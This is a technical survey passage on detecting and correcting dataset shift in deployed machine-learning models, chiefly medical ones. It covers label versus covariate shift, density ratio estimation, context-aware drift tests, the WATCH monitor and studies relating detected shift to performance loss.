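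Even if label shift is known to hold, the new label frequencies may not be recoverable. Recovering them requires the class distributions to be linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Tasche constructed an example in which the input takes only two values, the label can be any real number, and the share of one input value rises from 16% to 40%. Maximum likelihood estimation from three different starting points matched the 40% almost perfectly each time, but gave three clearly different label distributions.

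### Identifying the shift in medical images

Roschewitz and colleagues built a procedure that sorts detected shifts into prevalence shift (their term for label shift), covariate shift and a mixture of the two, without any new labels. It begins with their combined test of outputs and features. If that test rejects, the procedure continues as follows:

1. Estimate the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs, assuming label shift.
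2. Resample the reference images to match these frequencies.
3. Compare the features again with MMD. If the difference is no longer significant, report prevalence shift.
4. Otherwise, compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, report a mixed shift. In all other cases, report covariate shift alone.

The team created shifts by resampling real chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to change the share of ill patients or women, or the mix of scanners or data sources. They repeated each experiment 200 times, with 1,000 or 2,000 reference images (1,000 examinations for mammography), and counted how often the procedure identified the correct type of shift.

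| True shift | Deployment sample | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or data source | 500 images (250 examinations for mammography) | 89% |
| Prevalence combined with another shift | 1,000 images | 85% |

If step 3 runs at level 0.05, the highest possible accuracy for prevalence shifts is about 95%, because that test wrongly rejects 5% of the time. For mixed shifts, accuracy ranged from 75% for changes in sex ratio and prevalence in PadChest to 100% for the retinal photographs.

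These results are consistent with the impossibility proof of Garg and colleagues. The procedure works when a covariate shift alters the images in ways that no change in class frequencies could, as a new scanner usually does. Given only the positive and negative results of the disease test, it would attribute every shift in the example to prevalence. Step 3 also treats a failure to reject as evidence for the null hypothesis, so with a small sample it can miss a subtle change of scanner and report a pure prevalence shift. A finding of covariate shift doesn't show whether the equipment or the patients changed.

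### Assumptions between the two extremes

Real shifts can combine both kinds of change. Factorizable joint shift allows

q(x, y) = p(x, y) · a(x) · b(y),

which amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Setting a(x) = 1 gives label shift, and setting b(y) = 1 gives covariate shift. The extra freedom has a cost, as Tasche explains, because q(x) alone no longer determines the answer. In the disease example, only the ratio of b for ill patients to b for healthy ones matters. A ratio of 1 gives the covariate shift answer of 21% and a ratio of 3.9 gives the label shift answer of 30%. A ratio of 2 gives 26% and a ratio of 10 gives 36%, and they fit the 30.5% of positive results just as well. A user of this model needs a further constraint that comes from outside the data.

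Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, study a more specific case called conditional probability shift. The risk of disease changes at different rates in different groups z, such as age bands, while ill and healthy patients within each group look the same as before. In their example, the risk falls from 20% to 10% among younger people and rises from 40% to 50% among older people. If the groups are equally large, the overall prevalence stays at 30%. An ordinary label shift correction that correctly estimates this prevalence will leave the model alone, although its predictions are now wrong for both groups. The remedy is to apply the label shift correction separately for each z:

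q(y | x, z) ∝ p(y | x, z) · q(y | z)/p(y | z).

They estimate q(y | z) with an iterative method like the one for maximum likelihood above, and tested it on intensive care records. In one experiment, chronic lung disease affected 10% of both age groups in the reference sample, but 80% of the older group in deployment. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on ill and healthy patients, was 0.52 without correction, 0.62 with black box shift correction, 0.64 with maximum likelihood for label shift and 0.84 with their method. This shift was extreme, and they sampled patients by age and diagnosis, so their assumption was guaranteed to hold. When the disease rate in the reference sample was 20% and the shifts were milder, an older method designed for a similar assumption sometimes did better than theirs.

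### Concept shift and the value of labels

Label shift changes p(y | x), as the rise from 67% to 89% shows. Concept shift does too, but under label shift the class frequencies fully determine the change. The hardest case for a monitor to detect is a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Suppose a new variant doubles the prevalence of the disease to 20%, and the test now detects only 47.5% of ill patients. The share of positive results is 0.20 × 0.475 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 13.5%, the same as before, so no statistical test on the results can detect the change. But the risk of disease after a negative result has risen from 1.2% to 12%. More detailed inputs, such as symptoms, might reveal the variant, but only if their distribution has changed.

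With labelled deployment data, a test can separate these cases. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure each kind of change by a KL divergence and use the identity

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y | x) = KL(y) + KL(x | y).

In the disease example, with 30.5% positive results, the components are as follows.

| Divergence of Q from P | Label shift | Covariate shift |
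|---|---|---|
| Result and disease together | 0.154 | 0.097 |
| Result | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Disease | 0.154 | 0.054 |
| Disease given result | 0.057 | 0 |
| Result given disease | 0 | 0.042 |

Without labels, only the divergence of the result can be computed, and it is the same in both columns. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the divergences with classifiers that distinguish the two samples and test each one separately. To test whether p(x | y) has changed, they shuffle the sample tags only among cases with the same label, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. To test whether p(y | x) has changed, they replace the deployment labels with random draws from a fitted model of p(y | x). The second test has a weaker guarantee because errors in the fitted model can raise the false alarm rate.

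A few labels can be enough if they come from the right patients. To tell label shift from covariate shift in the example, the hospital could check whether 25 randomly chosen patients with positive results have the disease. If at least 21 do, it can reject the covariate shift figure of 67% at level 0.05, which would happen 85% of the time if the true figure were 89%. The same check would almost certainly miss the new variant, which raises the risk after a positive result only from 67% to 70%. To detect the variant, the hospital has to follow up patients who tested negative. Among 50 of them, three or more would have the disease about 2% of the time at the old risk and 95% of the time at the new one.

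## How does density ratio estimation connect detection with correction?

If a hospital can assume covariate shift, it can estimate its model's error rate on new patients before their diagnoses arrive. It does so by giving more weight to the reference patients who resemble the new ones. The right weight for an input x is the density ratio,

r(x) = q(x)/p(x),

which is how many times more common x is in deployment than in the reference. This ratio equals 1 for every input exactly when P = Q, so a test of whether r = 1 everywhere is a test for dataset shift. The same function turns averages over reference data into averages over deployment data, because p(x) cancels:

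E_P[r(X) f(X)] = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · f(x) = Σ q(x) f(x) = E_Q[f(X)].

In the disease test from the previous section, positive results rose from 13.5% to 30.5%, so r is 2.26 for a positive result and 0.80 for a negative one. Wrong positives made up 4.5% of the reference results and wrong negatives 1.0%. The reweighted error rate is 4.5 × 2.26 + 1.0 × 0.80 = 11.0%, which matches the earlier figure for covariate shift. If the change was a label shift, this estimate is too high, because the correct weights depend on the label.

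### The ratio from a classifier's odds

A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart already contains an estimate of r. With n reference inputs and m deployment inputs in the training set, the probability that an input x comes from deployment is

c(x) = m q(x) / (n p(x) + m q(x)).

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) gives m q(x)/(n p(x)), so

r(x) = (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 old X-rays and 500 new ones, and the classifier gives an image a 20% probability of being new. The odds are 0.25 and n/m is 10,000/500 = 20, so images like this one are 0.25 × 20 = 5 times as common in deployment as in the reference data.

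Weighting requires more accurate classifier probabilities than testing does. A test based on the AUC uses only the ranking of the inputs. With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives a weight of 99, so a calibration error of one percentage point can double an image's influence.

### Fitting the ratio directly

Another approach is to estimate p and q separately and divide. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) points out that dividing by an estimated quantity tends to magnify its error. If the true density in the denominator is 0.001 at some point and the estimate is 0.0005, the ratio doubles. Three older methods avoid this by fitting r directly.

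*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) describes **kernel mean matching**, which chooses weights for the reference inputs that minimise the MMD between the weighted reference sample and the deployment sample. The method gives no formula for weighting inputs outside the reference sample.

**KLIEP**, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a function r̂ that maximizes the average of log r̂ over the deployment sample. The average of r̂ over the reference sample must equal 1, since otherwise multiplying r̂ by a large constant would always improve the fit.

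**Least-squares importance fitting** minimises the average squared error of r̂ over P. The true r is unknown, but expanding the square gives

E_P[(r̂ − r)²] = E_P[r̂²] − 2 E_Q[r̂] + a constant,

because E_P[r̂ · r] = E_Q[r̂]. The user can estimate both remaining averages from the samples. If r̂ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as Gaussian bumps, the best weights come from solving a set of linear equations, according to *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026), provided the user doesn't force them to be non-negative.

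For the disease test, KLIEP and least squares both give 2.26 and 0.80 when r̂ can take a separate value for each result. Their estimates differ when the inputs are complex and r̂ has to generalise. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that users of both methods usually fix the functions in advance, whereas a neural network can learn them.

A fitted ratio also yields a test statistic. The average of log r̂ over the deployment sample estimates the KL divergence of Q from P. The least-squares counterpart is the Pearson divergence,

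E_P[(r − 1)²] = E_Q[r] − 1,

which some papers divide by two. It is zero only if r = 1 everywhere, and for the disease test it is 0.25. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) uses such an estimate in a permutation test. The result can depend on the direction of the comparison, since the divergence of Q from P differs from that of P from Q. To keep very large values from dominating, the paper fits a relative ratio, q(x)/(βq(x) + (1 − β)p(x)), which can never exceed 1/β.

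### How many reference inputs are left after reweighting

Unequal weights waste data. If one patient has a weight of 1,000 and a hundred others have a weight of 1, the weighted average is close to that one patient's value. The effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

is roughly the number of equally weighted inputs that would give the same precision. For large samples, as a fraction of n, it approaches 1/E_P[r²], which equals 1/(1 + E_P[(r − 1)²]). The Pearson divergence that reveals the shift therefore also sets the cost of correcting it. For the disease test, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 80%.

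For two normal distributions with unit variance and means μ apart, r(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2) and E_P[r²] = exp(μ²), so the fraction is exp(−μ²).

| Distance between means, μ | Accuracy of the best classifier | Effective share of the reference sample | Out of 10,000 reference inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 78% | 7,800 |
| 1 | 69% | 37% | 3,700 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.8% | 180 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.01% | 1 |

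As μ increases down the table, the shift becomes easier to detect but harder to correct. At μ = 2, a few dozen inputs are enough to detect the shift, but 10,000 labelled reference images estimate the new error rate only about as well as 180 labelled deployment images would. With many features, μ can be this large even if each feature shifts only slightly. For independent features, μ² is the sum of the squared differences in means, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in each of 100 features also reduces the effective sample size to 1.8% of the reference images.

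The effective sample size computed from the observed weights can be far too high. In the normal example, the average of r² depends mostly on inputs near x = 2μ. When μ = 3, that point is six standard deviations from the reference mean, and a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no inputs near it. The calculation then leaves out the largest weights, and the remaining weights look reasonably even.

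Users can raise the effective share by capping the weights or raising them to a power below 1, but this leaves part of the shift uncorrected. At μ = 2, taking the square root of each weight raises the effective share from 1.8% to 37%. The weighted reference sample then has a mean of 1, halfway to the deployment mean of 2.

### Inputs that the reference never contained

When a hospital retires the scanner that produced 40% of its images, the density ratio r is 0 for the old scanner's images and 1.67 for the rest, and the effective share is 60%. If the hospital instead buys a new scanner whose images are unlike any in the reference, the reference density p(x) is 0 for those images and r is infinite. This is the easiest shift to detect. For example, the log-odds statistic of Cai and colleagues becomes infinite if the classifier is certain where such an image came from. But weighting can't correct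 for this shift, because the reference contains no such images to weight.

A method that forces the weights to average 1 can hide this problem. If 40% of the deployment images come from the new scanner, the true ratio averages only 0.6 over the reference sample. KLIEP would scale the weights up until they average 1, and the resulting estimate would appear to cover all the deployment images when it covers only the other 60%. A check for deployment inputs with a very high c(x) should come before any correction.

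### Crossing large gaps in steps

A single classifier may estimate r badly even where the two distributions overlap in principle. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), and found that it appears when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For the normal distributions above, the divergence is μ²/2, so 20 nats corresponds to μ = 6.3. At that distance a classifier is almost perfectly accurate whether its estimate of r is good or bad, so training hardly improves the estimate.

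Their remedy is to build intermediate datasets by blending random pairs of inputs, one from each distribution:

x_k = √(1 − a_k²) · x₀ + a_k · x_m, with a_k rising from 0 to 1.

A separate classifier estimates the density ratio between each dataset and the next, and the product of these ratios is r. For μ = 6, six equal steps replace one task with 99.9% accuracy with six tasks with 69% accuracy each. In a one-dimensional example with a very narrow and a broad normal distribution, this method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In 320 dimensions, it was still accurate at 80 nats. Its weakness is that each classifier trains only on its own pair of datasets but is applied to every input, though Rhodes and colleagues did not find this a problem in their experiments.

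Later methods use a continuous path of distributions p_t between the two being compared and obtain log r(x) by adding up the rate of change of log p_t(x) along it. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of path matters greatly with a trained network, although every path gives the same answer in theory. Its method learns a path along which the rate of change varies as little as possible. On a 160-dimensional problem with a true divergence of 40 nats, the learned path gave an average estimate of 40.6, compared with 37.1 for a straight path and 33.5 for a standard path from image generation. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the computationally intensive summation along the path with a single step.

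These advances help measure a large shift but do little to correct for it. By the formula above, a divergence of 20 nats between two normal distributions leaves an effective share of exp(−40), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Even exact weights would not help, because practically no reference input lies where the deployment data are.

### Allowing for expected change

Many shifts are expected and need no alarm. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a camera whose reference pictures cover day and night. A night-time batch that shows only wolves and owls differs from the reference, so an ordinary test will raise an alarm every night, but an owl in a daytime batch would be unexpected. Their method lets the user choose a context c, such as the time of day, and tests whether the inputs have the same distribution given c as in the reference data, for every context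 that occurs in deployment.

If the context has only a few values, a team can simply compare night with night. For a continuous context, it can keep each reference input with probability proportional to q(c)/p(c), the density ratio of the context alone, and run an ordinary test on what remains. Cobb and Van Looveren used this subsampling as their baseline. Their own test works as follows:

1. Set aside a quarter of the deployment contexts.
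2. For each of these, compute an MMD in which inputs count only if their context is similar to it.
3. Average the results to get the test statistic.
4. Train a classifier to predict from the context alone whether an input comes from deployment. Redraw every input's sample tag at random with the predicted probability and recompute the statistic, 100 times, to find the p-value.

The redrawn tags keep most night pictures in the deployment group, whereas ordinary shuffling would mix day and night pictures evenly between the two groups. The redrawn samples therefore differ only in the permitted way.

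In simulations with 1,000 points per sample where only the spread of the context changed, shrinking by half, ordinary MMD rejected at level 0.05 in at least 96% of runs, while the context-aware test stayed close to its intended false alarm rate. The context-aware test also had more power than subsampling when the deployment contexts formed two separate clusters. With 512 points and a change in one cluster, it separated real changes from permitted ones with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for subsampling. Subsampling still compares inputs from different clusters, which adds noise.

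The context can also be the model's own predictions, so that a change in the mix of predicted classes raises no alarm. Cobb and Van Looveren tried this on ImageNet photographs in six broad classes. Unlike the context-aware test, subsampling raised too many false alarms, because it needed density estimates in six dimensions. The context-aware test was more powerful than ordinary MMD when the contents of only one or two classes changed, and about as powerful when three or more did.

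The method ignores changes in how often each context occurs. If a hospital chooses the scanner as context, the method will never detect a change in the mix of scanners, even one that harms the model. The method also needs reference data for every context, so a reference collected in summer can't be used to judge the first snowy week.

Sometimes a team knows the permitted ratio exactly, for instance because it has decided to process twice as many emergency X-rays. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) gives a permutation test for this case. The test gives more weight to shuffles that put inputs with a high ratio in the deployment group, and it controls the false alarm rate at any sample size. If the hypothesised ratio is constant, the test is the same as an ordinary permutation test.

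### Testing what is left after reweighting

Sometimes covariate shift is the permitted change, and the question is whether p(y | x) has stayed the same. Testing this requires pairs (x, y) from both samples. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that this is impossible for continuous data without further assumptions. Any test that keeps its false alarm rate at or below α for all such distributions has power of at most α against every alternative. This is because no value of x occurs twice, so a relation between x and y that oscillates fast enough could imitate any change. Usable tests therefore need an assumption, such as that the relation is smooth or that r is easy to estimate. The same limit applies to context-aware detection with a continuous context.

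The density ratio turns the problem into an ordinary two-sample test, because p(y | x) is unchanged exactly when

q(x, y) = r(x) · p(x, y).

A team can therefore weight each reference pair by r̂(x) and compare the weighted pairs with the deployment pairs, using MMD or a classifier. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues estimated r̂ on 80% of the data and ran the test on the remaining 20%. They also compared tests that need no density ratio. One of these, the generalised covariance measure, predicts y and the sample tag from x and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated.

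In one simulation with ten features, the average of y shifted by 0.5 at every x. With a large covariate shift, the distance between the input means was 2, and the effective share was 1.8%. With a small covariate shift, all features lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the effective share was nearly three quarters. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which each test rejected at level 0.05 at the largest sample size, 2,000.

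| Test | Large covariate shift, p(y \| x) unchanged | Large, changed | Small, unchanged | Small, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted MMD | 7 | 9 | 6 | 100 |
| Reweighted classifier | 2 | 9 | 6 | 99 |
| Conditional MMD, no density ratio | 6 | 49 | 8 | 100 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 4 | 70 | 6 | 93 |

When the covariate shift was large, the two reweighted tests almost never detected the change. An older test that ranks the pairs by a second estimated ratio, that of y given x, had a power of 69% there, so reweighting does not always fail. A poor estimate of r can also cause false alarms. On superconductor data with 81 features, several reweighted tests that estimated r with linear logistic regression rejected too often, and a more flexible kernel version of the regression reduced this problem considerably.

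### WATCH

WATCH, a monitor developed by Prinster and colleagues, applies the same idea to a stream. It is a conformal test martingale whose score is typically the model's prediction error, so it needs labels soon after each prediction. An ordinary conformal p-value weights all earlier scores equally when ranking the newest one, whereas WATCH weights each score by r̂(x). If only the inputs have shifted and r̂ is accurate, the weighted p-values are still independent and uniform, so the martingale's wealth does not tend to grow. The wealth grows if p(y | x) has changed, or if the covariate shift is too severe for r̂ to capture.

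A second, ordinary martingale tracks only the inputs. When its wealth passes a set level, WATCH starts training a classifier on the stream to estimate r̂ and stops adding new observations to the reference pool. The two martingales also allow a rough diagnosis. WATCH reports an extreme covariate shift if both raise an alarm and a concept shift if only the main one does. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A somewhat younger group of patients should cause no alarm, because the model has learned to handle such patients well. A much older group should cause an alarm, as should a new microbe that is unusually dangerous to children.

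They tested mild covariate shifts on data about medical spending, superconductors and bicycle rentals, introducing each shift after 500 observations. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, so no alarm was needed. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm on all three datasets and the weighted one on none. The new weights also made the prediction intervals narrower, while their coverage stayed at or above 90%.

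On slightly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH raised an average of 12.2 unnecessary alarms, compared with 34.3 for the ordinary martingale. Under the strongest corruption, WATCH was also faster, with an average delay of 130 images instead of 170. But it may sometimes tolerate too much corruption. In one example run, WATCH raised no alarm when 60% of the images had medium-strength brightness corruption, although Prinster and colleagues count corruption of that strength as harmful elsewhere in their experiments.

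The concept shift experiments compared WATCH with the method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which directly tracks how often the true value falls outside the prediction interval. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm.

| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Direct tracking, same guarantee | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Direct tracking, same guarantee |
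|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 176 | 985 | 150 | 224 |
| Bicycle rentals | 183 | 685 | 145 | 163 |
| Medical spending | 121 | 514 | 104 | 107 |

WATCH detected shifts more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but it was only slightly faster on two of the datasets when occasional false alarms were acceptable. Ordinary martingales were as fast as WATCH here, so the weighting did not slow detection.

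The false alarm guarantee applies only when r̂ is accurate, so an alarm caused by a badly fitted classifier does not count as false, although a hospital would probably see it as one. The diagnosis is also less reliable than the alarm, because it has no category for label shift. An epidemic changes both the inputs and p(y | x), so both martingales would eventually respond, and WATCH would report an extreme covariate shift. The hospital would then look for unfamiliar patients or equipment when it needed to update its estimate of prevalence.

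## Does a detected shift predict a drop in performance?

Suppose a model uses a blood marker to predict whether a patient will need intensive care. It predicts yes whenever the marker is high, which is the case for half of the reference patients. Of the patients with a high marker, 85% need intensive care, compared with 5% of the others. The model is therefore wrong for 15% of the high-marker patients and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. The table shows how four changes would affect that error rate.

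| Change | Effect on the inputs | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory processes samples at a different time of day | Average processing time moves by three standard deviations | 10% |
| A new drug cuts the share of high-marker patients who need intensive care to 45% | None | 30% |
| High markers become more common | Share rises from 50% to 80% | 13% |
| High markers become less common | Share falls from 50% to 20% | 7% |

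Processing time is in the patient's record, so a test can detect the change in it from a handful of patients. The change does no harm, because the model ignores processing time and the outcome doesn't depend on it. The drug triples the model's error rate, but a test on the model's inputs or outputs can't detect this, because the drug changes neither. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a similar example, in which a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination would greatly overestimate the risk of death afterwards.

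The last two changes produce the same KS statistic and MMD, but one raises the error rate and the other lowers it. We can't tell from a distance between P and Q whether the new cases are easier or harder.

### What theory guarantees

Write f_P(x) and f_Q(x) for the probability that y = 1 given x, before and after the shift. For any model that answers yes or no,

error on Q ≤ error on P + TV(P, Q) + E_Q|f_P(X) − f_Q(X)|.

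TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. If f stays fixed, the error rate can't change by more than TV. The last term accounts for concept shift, and estimating it requires labels from deployment.

For the new drug, TV is zero and the last term is 0.5 × 0.40, or 20 percentage points, so the bound equals the true error of 30%. For the processing time, the bound is nearly useless. The best classifier can tell old patients from new ones with 93% accuracy, which corresponds to a TV of 87 points, so the bound rises to 97% while the error rate stays at 10%.

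In 2019, Zhao and colleagues published a bound of the same form, using a distance that counts only differences the class of models could respond to. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out a remaining flaw. If the deployment data include inputs that never occurred in the reference data, such as images from a new type of scanner, f_P is undefined for those inputs. The concept shift term can then take any value, and even labelled data can't determine it.

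Their remedy is to pair each deployment input with nearby reference inputs, using the cheapest way of moving one distribution onto the other. If the loss is the absolute error, the bound becomes

error on Q ≤ error on P + L · S_cov + S_cpt,

where S_cov is essentially the average distance moved, S_cpt is the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs, and L is the steepest slope of the model's output. The slope applies in every direction, including directions the model ignores. If a smoothed version of the intensive care model had a slope of up to 0.5 per standard deviation, the change in processing time would add 1.5 to the bound on an error that can't exceed 1.

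In practice the bound can be much tighter than that. Chen and Xia trained a model on 60 families of enzymes and tested it on 120 others, and most of the estimated bounds were just above the actual errors. Concept shift accounted for much of the total. On an object recognition task where the picture style changed, the bound was looser but still followed the error during training. But computing S_cpt requires deployment labels, and a team with those labels can measure the error directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining a drop in performance than for predicting one.

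### How often concept shift is to blame

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected natural shifts from five tabular datasets and found that concept shift was the most common kind. In a talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, coauthor Namkoong reports 169 pairs of populations between which a model's performance fell significantly. In 80% of them, the drop was mainly due to concept shift.

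The attribution method comes from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). It compares the old and new relation between inputs and labels only on inputs that are reasonably common in both populations. It builds a shared distribution S of these inputs by reweighting both samples with a classifier trained to tell them apart. Suppose the new drug arrives just as the share of patients with a high marker rises to 80%. If the density of S is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), 68% of the patients in S have a high marker, and the error rate changes as follows.

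| Patients | Relation between marker and outcome | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Old | 10% |
| Shared | Old | 12% |
| Shared | New | 39% |
| Deployment | New | 45% |

Concept shift accounts for the step from 12% to 39%, or 27 of the 35 points. The other two steps come from changes in how common each input is.

Namkoong describes a model trained on Californians that predicted income poorly in Puerto Rico. The cause was concept shift, which arose because the model had no information about the languages people spoke. Adding that information improved its performance. Whether a shift counts as concept shift therefore depends on which features the data include. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives missing variables as a main reason concept shift is so common in tables. It is rarer in images, since people tend to label the same picture the same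 way wherever they are.

The 80% figure applies only to pairs with a significant loss, and many of those pairs compare different places, such as US states, instead of one place at different times. The figure doesn't show that input tests would have failed to detect a shift. The populations of California and Puerto Rico differ in many recorded features, so a test would probably detect a shift between them. But the size of the test statistic would reflect those differences and not the missing language variable.

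### Shift and accuracy in hospital data

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. It compared samples of 500 images from periods about a month apart, using MMD on an autoencoder's features combined with a classifier's outputs. The p-value fell below 0.05 some time after the first COVID-19 wave began, and again some time after it ended. But the classifier's average AUC over 14 findings hardly changed.

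The shift may have been harmless, but an average AUC can also hide a drop in performance. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it could not lower the score directly. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of two hospital sites, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. They also used software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, and a shift can affect that software too.

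Other simulations added patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 became significant only at 30%. The AUC was stable in most of these experiments, so the difference in sensitivity had little to do with how much performance dropped.

Koch and colleagues reported the model's performance on each group of patients and how easily tests detected a shift towards that group. The table shows the model's performance alongside the detection results for their classifier test, with 500 test images per sample. Across all patients, the model detected eye disease that warrants referral with 94% accuracy and 66% sensitivity.

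| Deployment sample contains only | Training images for reliable detection | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in sensitivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 100 | +1 | −12 |
| Patients of African descent | 500 | −3 | −3 |
| Asian patients | 500 | +1 | −6 |
| Patients with other eye conditions | 500 | −4 | +16 |
| Latin American patients | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | more than 30,000 | 0 | 0 |

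The two shifts that were hardest to detect were also harmless, which gives some support to the idea that bigger shifts do more damage. The other shifts did not follow this pattern. The shift to White patients was the easiest to detect, and it slightly raised accuracy while causing the model to miss 12 more of every 100 patients with disease. The shift to patients with other eye conditions lowered accuracy but caused the model to miss fewer patients with disease. Asian patients made up only 5% of the test images, so their six-point drop may be due to chance. Koch and colleagues suggest that tests detect a group more easily if it is rare in the reference data, and a model can still be accurate on a rare group.

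A study of hospital records was more favourable to monitoring. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran MMD on the outputs of a model that predicts death within two weeks, using data from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The test detected shifts towards younger patients and patients from nursing homes, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It did not detect a change in the ratio of men to women, which made little difference to the model, or an upgrade of a third blood test.

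The detected shifts generally came with worse performance, but the size of the drop varied greatly between patient groups, and some groups saw an improvement. After one blood test became less common, the AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. When the team applied a model from community hospitals to academic ones, the AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over but rose by 0.07 for younger patients.

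Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, looked for a link between changes in data over time and model performance, using 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They grouped the years by how similar their data were. They then trained a model to predict mortality on each year, tested it on every other year and grouped the years again by performance. Both groupings split the period in two at about the time the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes. Models did worse when one of the training and test sets came from before the switch and the other from after it.

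Fisher's exact test gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 for most comparisons of the two groupings, but these overstate the evidence because the test treats the 12 years as independent. Neighbouring years resemble each other, so any gradual trend tends to divide them into an early and a late block. If two series each split at a random point, the splits would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time. The study documents one harmful shift well, but it can't show how often a shift of that size is harmful.

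### Is it worth monitoring the inputs?

The main argument for monitoring inputs is speed. Subasri and colleagues had to allow for delays in collecting and reporting outcomes, while a wrong unit or an empty field changes the inputs on the day the fault occurs. They found that updating the model after a shift alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. (They also report a gain of 0.44 in AUC over a model left unchanged during the pandemic. That is hard to believe, because it would put the unchanged model at 0.56 or below.)

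Input monitoring can also reveal that a team's performance checks are out of date. In an example similar to one from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, matching its patient mix. The model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the measured error is 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses but the hospital keeps sampling 90 men and 10 women, the measured error stays at 9.2% while the true error rises to 18.8%.

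However, Kore and colleagues accept that input monitoring adds nothing to safety if accurate labels arrive promptly. It can also create a lot of unnecessary work. For example, out of 100 weekly batches, 30 might contain a harmless shift and five a harmful one. A monitor that detects 97% of shifts and has a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 37 alarms, and about 32 of them would need no action. Staff who investigate that many unnecessary alarms may start to ignore alarms.

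*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating shift and degradation as separate hypotheses. If the first test detects a shift in the data, a second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a stated tolerance. This limits labelling to periods after an alarm, which helps if labels are expensive. The first test still misses a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs, so a hospital also needs to label a few random cases when there is no alarm. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

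### Does a larger statistic mean more harm?

Badea and colleagues tested this by applying 30 artificial changes to chest X-rays, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. They measured harm to two classifiers mainly by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. MMD detected 97% of the changes when applied to the classifiers' internal features, reduced to 64 principal components, and 52% when applied to their outputs.

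They also constructed shifts that could not change the classifiers' outputs. The last layer of each classifier multiplies the features by a matrix W, so adding any vector δ with Wδ = 0 leaves every output unchanged. MMD on the features detected all six of these shifts, while MMD on the outputs detected none. The feature statistics ranked between the 60th and 97th percentiles of those for real image changes, so a shift with no effect on the model can produce a larger statistic than almost every blurred or noisy batch.

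Badea and colleagues tested whether a statistic could predict the amount of harm by fitting a line relating the two on nine kinds of change and one classifier, then applying it to the tenth kind and the other classifier. Always guessing the average harm gave a mean error of 0.0148. Using the change in average predicted probabilities reduced this to 0.0068, while MMD on the features was no better than guessing the average. Part of the improvement arises because the Brier score is computed from the same predicted probabilities.

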